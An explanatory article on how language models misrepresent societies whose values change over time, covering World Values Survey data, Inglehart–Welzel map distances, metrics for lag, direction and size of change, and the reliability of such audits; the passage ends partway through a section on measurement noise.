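# Language models that misrepresent changing societies: representational harms, cultural-awareness rules and audits

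## How a language model can misrepresent a changing society

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text to write text of its own. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. People use them, among other things, to learn about other people. What a model conveys about a society's values or practices sometimes does not match the best evidence, and this mismatch is *cultural miscalibration*. The evidence includes how the society has changed, because attitudes to religion, marriage or authority can change a lot in a generation, and a description that was once accurate may now be wrong.

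A language model can give nearly the same picture of a society for different years, although surveys show that the society changed. This is called *temporal flattening*. In the survey data compiled for *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022. But when the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, to estimate how Canadians had answered in each year, the two estimates were much alike. (The dates are probably the start of one survey round and the end of a later one, since Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, list the Canadian interviews under 2000, 2006 and 2020.) A single answer isn't enough to detect temporal flattening, because the estimate for 2022 might be quite good on its own.

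Because people in every country disagree, an estimate of public opinion has to match the *response distribution*, the percentage of a population that chooses each answer to a question. In another of Saha and colleagues' examples, 46.5% of people in France in 2010 agreed or strongly agreed that the public worries too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. By 2020, only 17.4% did.

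### Describing a population and answering by its values

Writers on "cultural alignment" often conflate describing a society's values with deciding which values a model should follow. A survey can estimate what share of Canadians think abortion can be justified, within its margin of error, but it can't settle whose values the model's answer should follow when a Canadian asks for advice.

The experiments differ in whether the model has to report a society's answers or impersonate one of its members. Saha and colleagues told each model to "estimate the distribution of responses among people in this country and time period". In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues told the model that it was an average human being, born and living in a given country, and had it fill in the questionnaire. Both are forms of *cultural prompting*, which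 means naming a country or culture in the prompt to shift the answers towards it.

A model that avoids giving its own moral view can still misrepresent the views of a country's people. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It mostly chose "depends on the situation" and added that an AI system does not make moral judgements. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians choose, and 0.5% on "morally acceptable", which 42.1% choose.

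Matching a population's opinions more closely is not always desirable. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, point out that a closer match could mean matching racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offer their measurements as a way to examine models and warn developers against simply maximising the score. These objections are strong against making a model answer according to a group's values but much weaker against describing the population accurately, since a model can report that a third of a population holds a racist view without endorsing it, and can report what both parties think.

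The difference between describing a society's values and obeying them matters to anyone drafting a *cultural-awareness requirement*, a legal, contractual or voluntary duty to make, test or document a model so that it represents cultures adequately. A clause demanding "alignment with national values" could require the model either to report those values correctly or to obey them. Under the second reading, a developer might have to build discrimination into a product wherever a majority approves of it. A duty to describe accurately is narrower, and an inspector can check the model's descriptions against a survey, so description is the main subject here.

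The narrower duty, which covers only how a model describes people, would miss a case that worries Tao and colleagues. A person who drafts emails with a model's help may come across as more trusting, or more supportive of gender equality, than they are, even though the model has not described anyone.

### Wrong place, wrong time, no movement

Descriptions of a changing society can fail in three ways, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that the share of adults in some country who accept divorce was 15% in 1990 and has risen by 15 percentage points every decade since. Three models estimate that share for three different years:

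| | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Model in the wrong place | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Model in the wrong time | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Model with no movement | 58% | 59% | 60% |

One model matches the country's pace of change exactly, but its figures fit a more liberal society. Another always describes the country as it was ten years earlier. A third describes the country as if it had always been the way it is now, so it is exactly right for 2020 but misses the change that came before.

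So a check against the most recent survey, which measures *snapshot alignment*, would fail two of these models and pass the static one. Detecting the static model requires a check of *change alignment*, which is how well a model reproduces the direction, size and timing of the change in the surveys. A single answer is also not enough to distinguish lag from misplacement. An estimate of 45% for 2020 could equally come from a model that is ten years behind or from one that describes a more traditional neighbour instead. Lag cannot be detected in a society that has barely changed.

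Real models make a mix of these errors. The answers about Russia look like an error of place, judging from one year's data, and the Canadian estimates are a failure to move. Tests from 2026 also found lag. Models prompted with a country's name but no date often gave answers closer to an older survey than to the newest one.

### The World Values Survey and its map

To judge whether a model's picture of a society is out of date, researchers need *reference data*, meaning surveys or other evidence to compare it with. Most of this research relies on the World Values Survey, a network of social scientists who have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. The survey has had over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. The latest complete round covered 66 countries, with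 more than 1,000 people in each, according to Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks as a first language.

Interviews take place in waves that last several years. Wave 4 ran from 1999 to 2004, Wave 5 from 2005 to 2009, Wave 6 from 2010 to 2014 and Wave 7 from 2017 to 2022, though the organisers added Indian interviews from 2023 before closing the wave, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Each wave uses a new sample, so the survey follows populations rather than individuals.

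The World Values Survey has gaps in its coverage over time. National investigators have to raise the money for their own fieldwork (World Values Survey, 2025), and some countries miss waves. Canada has no Wave 6 data, which leaves nothing between 2006 and 2020. Wave 8 began in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, but the organisers had not released the data when Saha and colleagues wrote. A model that matches the latest available survey of Canada therefore reflects the country as it was in 2020.

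The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's questions into a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, an index of "post-materialism" and an index of personal autonomy.

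The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top, and mostly concerns religion, obedience and national pride. One of its questions is whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something the respondent does not mind. Answering "good" counts as traditional. The abortion question is also part of this axis.

The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which include tolerance, political participation and quality of life. For one of the questions behind this axis, people pick the two most important national goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Picking order and prices moves a person's score towards survival, while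 picking a say in government and free speech moves it towards self-expression.

A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores on each axis. Researchers can put a model's answers through the same arithmetic and measure the straight-line distance between the two points:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{survey}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{survey}})^2}$$

Because two numbers summarize the answers to ten questions, opposite errors on two of the questions can cancel out and leave the country in the right position.

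### Why societies move at different speeds, and sometimes turn back

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) links a country's movement on the map to prosperity, education, longer lives and smaller families. As a population gains these, its descendants become more secular and more self-expressive, and the country drifts from the lower left towards the upper right. In Inglehart's theory, the change comes through descendants because people form their basic values while young and largely keep them. Those who grew up with scarcity continue to prize security, so the national average shifts mainly as younger generations replace older ones. The speed of change should therefore vary a good deal between countries. The average can move fast in a country that grew rich within one lifetime, because grandparents and grandchildren grew up in very different conditions, but it should move little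 where living conditions have hardly changed.

Changes in a society's values can also reverse. Daryani and colleagues cite earlier research on several successor states of the Soviet Union, which turned back towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. In some rich democracies, the spread of self-expression values provoked a traditionalist reaction among the generations it had left behind. In Daryani and colleagues' own sample of 40 countries, ten moved in a clear direction, four barely moved, and six reversed direction (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe). The data were inconclusive about the path of the other twenty.

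The survey's organisers call the general drift an "emancipatory moral progression". An auditor should be wary of building that drift into a test, because a model that moved every country up and to the right over time would often appear accurate even if it had no information about any particular country.

### Representational harm and audits

*Representational harm* is the harm a depiction does to a group by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it, as distinct from the harm of denying its members a loan or a job. A static picture of a society can cause representational harm because, as Daryani and colleagues argue, it makes the values of one moment look like the permanent nature of a people. An outdated percentage does not always cause such harm.

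Tao and colleagues use *audit* to mean a systematic assessment of a hard-to-inspect algorithm through its outputs. Anyone with access to the model can perform one. Durmus and colleagues worked at Anthropic and tested their own company's model, so they could read the probability it assigned to each answer. Clients can also run audits; a ministry that buys a tutoring system might test it on the lessons its pupils will see. The other auditors are independent bodies, mostly universities so far, though *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* has three authors, two of whom belong to the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy organisation. Outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's internal probabilities and have to ask it to state its percentages in words.

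A developer knows its system best but also has the most to lose from a bad audit result, which is a reason for rules to specify who conducts the audit as well as what it measures.

### From whose opinions to which year

Early researchers tested whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups within the United States. On most topics, the gap between the models and the general public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback (people's ratings of their answers) leaned further towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed poorly. Because the study compared the models only with Americans, it can show a skew towards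 some groups of Americans but not a Western skew, although later papers cite it as evidence of one.

Durmus and colleagues compared a language model's answers to 2,556 questions from two international surveys with the answers of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. When the questions were translated into Russian, the model's answers were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

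Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map beside 107 countries and territories. With no country in the prompt, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a given country, cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it within 0.36 of Jordan. But telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

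The headline results of all three studies concern default answers, which the models gave when they were not asked about any particular population. These results show a skew in how the models answer, but they are only indirect evidence of how the models describe Egyptians or Finns. The results with a named country are better evidence of that.

Liu and colleagues still found the skew when they tested newer models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with opinion in the United States and 0.79 with opinion in Egypt, and it did not match Chinese opinion especially well either. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports a related pattern in which models represent attitudes to health more faithfully for internet users and for countries where more people are online.

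Studies of how language models represent societies were late to consider change over time. Liu and colleagues compared two models with three successive waves of the World Values Survey and found the closest match with the newest wave, but only for a handful of countries that the models already matched well. They did not ask the models about earlier years, so the comparison could not show whether a model can recognize that a society has changed. Two studies from the autumn of 2026, one by Daryani and colleagues and one by Saha and colleagues, tested this directly. Both found that models were better at describing where a society stands than how it has changed.

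## Measuring how far a model keeps up with social change

To test whether a model's picture of a society keeps up with changes in that society, researchers need surveys from at least two different years and the model's estimate for each year. Most tests of cultural alignment still use a single survey. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four recent models with people's answers in thirteen countries, but all the answers come from the latest wave of the World Values Survey.

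Daryani et al. and Saha et al. both used several survey waves and nearly the same method. They chose questions repeated across waves, asked models to estimate the answers with and without a year in the prompt, put the survey results and the estimates on one scale, and compared how the two changed over time. The main difference is that Daryani et al. tracked each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which combines many questions, while Saha et al. scored each question separately.

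### Choosing questions and countries

Measuring change requires questions that interviewers asked in the same form in different years. Saha and colleagues found 408 such questions in the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats each topic, such as religion or the environment, about once a decade. They kept only questions with ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", because their measure of distance requires an order. They also required at least 500 respondents per country and year. For each question and country, they paired the oldest available survey with the newest, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, covering 1985 to 2022. More than two thirds of the pairs come from the Social Survey Programme.

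Daryani and colleagues included only countries with at least three surveys, because two points can't show a change of direction. Using Waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey, they found 40 such countries, 14 surveyed four times and 26 three times, for a total of 134 combinations of country and wave. They didn't require all four waves because that would have favoured countries that can afford regular surveys.

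The researchers also kept countries with incomplete questionnaires. The gaps are mostly in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, and dropping those countries would have removed some of the most interesting cases. The map's ten questions produce thirteen scores, because one question, about the qualities that children should learn at home, counts four times. Egypt's position is based on ten of the thirteen scores (those for God, abortion and homosexuality are missing) and Iraq's on eight. For each country, the researchers left out the same scores in every wave and in the model's answers, so that the country's positions would be comparable.

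A longer period leaves fewer questions to compare. Liu and colleagues found 75 suitable questions common to Waves 5, 6 and 7, and adding Wave 4 would have cut the number to 48.

### Asking the model for percentages

Researchers can estimate a model's response distribution from the probabilities it assigns to each answer, but these tend to concentrate on one or two options far more than real opinion does, and companies often don't disclose them. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, but the variation between its answers doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement among Egyptians or Canadians. All three groups therefore asked the model to state the percentage for each answer directly, a method that did better than the other two in an earlier comparison.

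Daryani and colleagues asked about three kinds of population:

- "a population of adults", with no country or year, which gives a baseline
- adults living in a named country, which shows how the model describes that country by default
- adults living in that country in the year of a particular survey, which shows whether the description changes with the date.

They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Because a model's percentages can vary each time, they repeated every question ten times and averaged the results. For the question about children, they gave the model the whole list of qualities at once, as interviewers do. Respondents can name only five, so choosing one quality leaves fewer choices for the rest.

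Saha and colleagues tested six models: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. They asked each question once, with the models' randomness set to zero. A model with no information about Moroccan attitudes to religious institutions will also miss any change in them. To separate this lack of information from failure to track change, they first asked each question without a year, checked how close the answer came to any survey of that country, and discarded the quarter of cases with the worst match. This left about 7,770 pairs per model. The filter makes the test easier for the models because it removes the subjects on which they have the least information.

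### Putting surveys and estimates on one map

For most of the map's questions, the researchers turn the model's percentages into an average answer, then calculate how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) it is above or below the World Values Survey average. On a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable, survey respondents average 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21. If a model's estimate for a country averages 6, the country's score on this question is (6 − 3.58) / 3.21, or about 0.75.

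A country's position on each axis is the average of its scores, with signs set so that higher values are more secular or more self-expressive. Daryani and colleagues weighted all scores equally so that they could apply the same rule to people and models. Any gap between the two therefore comes from their answers rather than the method of averaging.

Other researchers calculate the weights statistically and stretch the result to fit the published map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which follows the method of Tao and colleagues, multiplies one axis by 1.81 and the other by 1.61. Distances on the two kinds of map are not comparable, so the average gap of 1.57 that Tao and colleagues found for GPT-4o doesn't mean it is ten times worse than a model with a gap of 0.157 on the equal-weight map. On that map, countries lie within roughly 0.70 of zero on each axis, and the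 average country is 0.40 from the centre, which is a useful scale for judging the results.

### Position and implicit anchor

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced this distance to 0.153 to 0.238, which is good by the yardstick of 0.40. The table gives Daryani and colleagues' main results for each model.

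| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the latest survey | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Countries for which the latest wave fits best | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Average lag behind the latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of change captured, ten directional countries | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Timing signal (0 = no information) | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
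| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average distance hides large differences between countries. Across the four models, the error was only 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, as large as the average country's distance from the centre of the map. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan came next, so four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. A shortage of text does not obviously explain these errors, because most of these countries have plenty of text online in their own languages.

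All the models except Gemini placed countries too far towards self-expression. Qwen also portrayed them as too secular, while the other three portrayed them as slightly too traditional.

A model that does well on the value map may still give poor estimates of how people in a society judge everyday behaviour. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 90 societies, in which respondents rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 (1 would be a perfect match), although they did better on kissing and flirting.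 By contrast, Daryani and colleagues found that most models kept countries about as far apart on the value map as the surveys do. The clearest exception was Claude, whose estimates covered only 65% of the real spread between traditional and secular countries.

The *implicit anchor* is the survey wave closest to the answer a model gives when the prompt names a country but no year. Daryani and colleagues measured it only in the 36 countries whose survey results had changed noticeably, because a stable country's waves are all similar. Averaged over those countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest wave, but the margin was sometimes small. Claude's answers were 0.180 from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before.

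The models do worse when countries are counted one at a time. Claude best matched the latest survey wave for 36% of countries and Qwen for 58%, and the average lag ranged from 4.5 to 7.0 years. Random errors can only increase the measured lag, because no wave is newer than the latest. The lag also counts back from each country's last survey, which for most countries took place between 2017 and 2020, so someone who asks about a country in 2026 gets a picture that is more out of date than the lag suggests.

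### Direction and size

To compare movement, the researchers draw an arrow on the map from a country's first surveyed position to its last, and another between the model's estimates for the same two years. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the survey's arrow and $\mathbf{m}$ the model's, two numbers describe how well they match:

$$\text{direction} = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{|\mathbf{m}|\,|\mathbf{s}|} \qquad\qquad \text{size} = \frac{|\mathbf{m}|}{|\mathbf{s}|}$$

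The direction score is 1 if both arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A size of 0.5 means the model shows the country moving half as far as it really did.

The models got the direction roughly right for most of the moving countries. Depending on the model, the angle between the arrows was under 90° for 83% to 92% of these countries, and under 45° for 50% to 69%. Much of this agreement could simply reflect the general drift towards secular and self-expression values, which nearly every country in the sample followed.

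The models did worse on the size of the change. Daryani and colleagues rely on the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, including Canada, Germany, Turkey and Brazil. If a country moved one way and then back, its net change is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio. For the median country among the ten, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the real change.

In the four countries that had barely changed (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus), the models overestimated the change instead. The surveys show a median change of 0.097, while the models' estimates changed by 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to prove much, but this finding is consistent with the previous one. The models seem to estimate a middling amount of change for each country, largely regardless of how much it really changed.

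### Timing

A model that gives every country the same steady push contains no information about when any particular country changed. To test for such information, Daryani and colleagues split each path into steps from one wave to the next and used a permutation test, which compares the real order of the steps with shuffled ones. They first calculated how well each of the model's steps matched the direction of the country's real step in the same period. Then they shuffled the model's steps, so that its step for 2005–2012 might stand against what the country did in 2012–2017, and calculated the match again. For a country with $n$ steps, the timing signal is the difference:

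$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{m}_i,\mathbf{s}_i)\;-\;\operatorname*{average}_{\text{orderings }\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{m}_{\pi(i)},\mathbf{s}_i)$$

A model that changes by the same step each time scores zero, because shuffling its steps changes nothing. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the steps, so the test measures whether a model changed direction when the country did, but not whether it sped up when the country did.

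Gemini's signal of 0.123 was clearly above zero, and Claude's signal of 0.085 was only just above it. GPT's and Qwen's could easily be due to chance. Most countries have only three surveys, which give two steps that can be shuffled in only one way. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals were stronger (0.204 for Gemini), and GPT's was also above zero. When the researchers left out the nine countries with missing scores, only Gemini's signal remained. Qwen showed no timing signal in any version of the test, even though it captured more of the size of the change than any other model and would have ranked first in an audit that scored only size.

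### Reversals

Before testing whether models reproduce reversals, the researchers had to decide which countries had reversed. They calculated the straightness of each country's path by dividing the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the path's full length. A country that moves 0.3 in one direction and then 0.2 straight back has a path of 0.5 but ends 0.1 from where it began, so its straightness is 0.2.

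Sampling error can make a straight path look bent, so Daryani and colleagues recalculated every path 2,000 times with randomly redrawn respondents. They counted a path as a reversal only if its straightness stayed below 0.5 across the whole margin of error, it turned sharply, and a separately constructed index of the same values had a similar bend. Vietnam failed the last check, which reduced the number of reversals from seven to six.

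In seven of the 24 cases (six countries for each of four models), the model's estimates turned sharply, by at least 120°, at the right wave. In only four of those seven did the estimates also cover at least half the real distance: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right wave, close to the real 146°, but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen's estimates never turned by more than 99°.

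### Measuring one question by hand

To keep opposite changes from cancelling out, as they can on the map, Saha and colleagues compare full response distributions for single questions, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance that respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by the length of the scale gives a number between 0 and 1. For a question with $K$ evenly spaced answers,

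$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people in distribution $p$ who chose answer $j$ or an earlier one.

In one of their examples, interviewers asked Bangladeshis in 1996 and 2018 whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country. The table adds an invented model's estimates for the same years.

| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
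|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1996 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 70.1% |
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| Invented model, 1996 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Invented model, 2018 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |

Adding up the survey's answers from the left gives 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 for 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 for 2018. The differences are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points, so

$$W_{\text{survey}} = \frac{0.121+0.322+0.313}{3} \approx 0.252$$

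In other words, the average Bangladeshi answer moved about a quarter of the way along the scale, towards approval of army rule. The invented model's running totals are 5, 20 and 50 for 1996, and 8, 28 and 58 for 2018. They differ by 3, 8 and 8 points:

$$W_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.03+0.08+0.08}{3} \approx 0.063$$

The size of the model's change, or *magnitude ratio*, is 0.063 / 0.252, which is about 0.25. For direction, Saha and colleagues take the cosine between the two lists of differences:

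$$\cos\theta = \frac{12.1\times3+32.2\times8+31.3\times8}{\sqrt{12.1^2+32.2^2+31.3^2}\;\sqrt{3^2+8^2+8^2}} \approx 0.9999$$

The model gets the direction of the change almost exactly right but estimates only a quarter of its size. Its estimate for 2018 is quite close to the survey, at a distance of 0.064, and would pass a test against that year alone. Its estimate for 1996 is about twice as far off, at 0.124.

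A multiple-choice test would have missed the change, because "very bad" was the most common answer in both years. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted.

### What the question-by-question test found

Saha and colleagues sorted the pairs by how far opinion had moved. They called a pair stable if the distance was 0.03 or less, because survey sampling alone can produce a difference of that size. They called shifts of at least 0.10 strong and shifts of at least 0.20, like the one in Bangladesh, very strong. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. The ranges below run from the lowest result among the six models to the highest.

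| | Stable | Moderate | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates accurate for both years | 54–80% | 44–66% | 23–37% | 10–20% |
| Same estimate for both years | – | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
| Median magnitude ratio, where the estimates differ | – | 0.60–0.95 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Median direction score, where the estimates differ | – | 0.21–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

When a society had changed more, the models were better at identifying the direction of the change but worse at estimating its size. On very strong shifts, GPT-5.4 had a median direction score of 0.92 but a median ratio of 0.26, which is close to the invented model in the Bangladeshi example. These ratios make the models look better than they are, because they leave out the pairs for which a model gave exactly the same percentages for both years.

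The researchers also checked whether each estimate was closer to its own year's survey or the other year's. For 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate shift, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same survey, which was the older one and the newer one about equally often. In only 9% to 15% of the pairs was each estimate closer to its own year's survey.

The models' dated answers can be compared with a static forecast, which uses the model's answer to the question without a year for both dates. For moderate shifts, the static forecast was accurate for both years in 48% to 68% of cases, slightly better than the dated answers. Asking about a specific year generally gave worse results than leaving the year out when changes were small or moderate. The dated answers did better than the static forecast when shifts were strong, and the static forecast was never right about both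 years when shifts were very strong.

The models also produced false changes. In 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, the two estimates differed by more than the 0.03 that sampling could explain. A test of only societies that changed would miss this error and could score a model higher for exaggerating change.

The models did much worse on some topics than on others. On democracy and political engagement, they were accurate for both years in 71% of the stable pairs, but in only 17% of those with strong or very strong shifts. On the family, they were accurate for both years in 40% of the pairs with such shifts, although opinions had moved further than on any other topic in the Social Survey Programme. The models got the direction right in 94% of the large shifts on the family, but in only about half of those on democracy, social inequality and work.

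Regional gaps appeared only when opinion had moved a lot. In the World Values Survey data, accuracy on stable questions was almost the same in Western countries (71%), the Middle East and North Africa (72%) and sub-Saharan Africa (73%). After strong or very strong shifts it fell to:

- 35% in Western countries
- 29% in Latin America
- 28% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia
- 21% in East Asia
- 19% in sub-Saharan Africa
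- 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, and also in South and Southeast Asia.

In the Social Survey Programme's data, the gap was much smaller, with 30% in Western countries and 23% to 29% in the other regions with enough data. The regional disadvantage may therefore depend partly on which questions and countries a survey includes. Still, anyone who tested these models only on stable attitudes would conclude that they serve all regions about equally well.

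### Naming the year helps little

Daryani and colleagues found that adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed a model's average distance from that survey by less than 0.01. This is a weak test, because a question with no date already implies the present, but it does show that naming a recent year won't correct a model's lag behind social change.

Saha and colleagues also tried older years. Naming a year improved 20% to 44% of the estimates, depending on the model and on whether the year was old or new, and worsened a similar share. Often it made no difference. In half of the cases, GPT-4o gave exactly the same percentages when given the newer year as when given no year.

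The exception was an older year in a society where opinion had since moved by at least 0.20. Naming that year brought all six models closer to the survey, but only by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, which is far too little to recover the earlier opinion.

### Where the studies agree and differ

Liu and colleagues' result looks more reassuring because the models they tested matched the newest of three waves best. They scored each wave with the same Wasserstein distance, subtracted from 1 and averaged over the 75 questions. But they also averaged over countries, which can hide differences between them. In Daryani and colleagues' results, the latest wave also fits best on average, but an older one fits better for about half of the individual countries. In Saha and colleagues' data, the newest survey was the closest match for 46% to 48% of the combinations of question and country. For Llama, that is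 only slightly more often than would be expected if the year were picked at random.

For each model, Liu and colleagues also included only five to eight countries, all of which the model already matched well. For GPT-5 these included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are among the countries that Daryani and colleagues' models placed worst. Both findings can be true because the studies used different measures. Liu and colleagues counted a country as well matched if the model's answers resembled opinion there about as closely as the world's average opinion does, a standard that can be easy to meet. Their prompts also didn't name a country, so they measured whose opinions the models' default answers resemble, whereas Daryani and colleagues measured how the models describe a named country.

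Only the other two studies have evidence on change itself, and they agree on the main points. The models follow large changes in roughly the right direction but understate their size, and they show movement where there was little. They reproduce 45% to 68% of the real change on the map, but 26% to 40% of the strongest shifts on single questions. These estimates differ partly because the questions were picked for having moved so much, and partly because the two studies tested different models.

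Developers have since released newer models than those tested, and no published study seems to have measured how well they track change. They are likely to do better in some respects, but not necessarily in all. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the older GPT-4o at every level of change, and gave identical estimates for both years much less often. But when its estimates did differ, it captured less of the very strong shifts (a median of 26%, against 36% for GPT-4o). Both groups have published their code, so anyone with access to a newer model and the survey files can run the same tests.

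## Checking whether the measurements can be trusted

Rerunning a test is useful only if the results depend more on the model than on how the researchers phrased the questions. Social scientists distinguish *reliability*, getting the same result when you measure again, from *validity*, measuring what you set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Tests of how models represent societies can lack reliability, validity or both.

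### Answers that change with the wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind survey-based studies of language models. The first is *stability*, that a model's answers stay the same when only the format of the question changes. The second is *extrapolability*, that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others. The third is *steerability*, that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country.

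To test stability, researchers gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four possible answers each. They reversed the order of the answers, or had the model reply with an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, models rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six value dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

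The comparison with countries is slightly unfair to the models. A national average can take any value, but a model that must pick one of four answers can only move in steps of 0.33, almost three times the standard deviation between countries. If the model is evenly split between two neighbouring answers, a trivial change can switch its answer and make it seem to match a different culture.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, then by fewer. When they used only a few dimensions, the groups resembled the full grouping little more than by chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so it isn't a defect of the models. It does mean that a model's good position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is weak evidence about subjects the map leaves out.

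The results were worse when the researchers steered models by prompting them to answer like people from a particular country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as one country's answers were from another's. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Forced choices probably inflate these ratios too, because national averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale. By contrast, when Daryani and colleagues asked models for percentages, naming the country reduced their distance from the survey results by 61% to 71%.

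The format of a question can create an apparent value system. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. They don't think such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid", but they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, and have someone try to disprove the result.

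### When noise is larger than the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad, in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. They had 12 models answer the map's ten questions as a human being of no particular country. For each model and question, they calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

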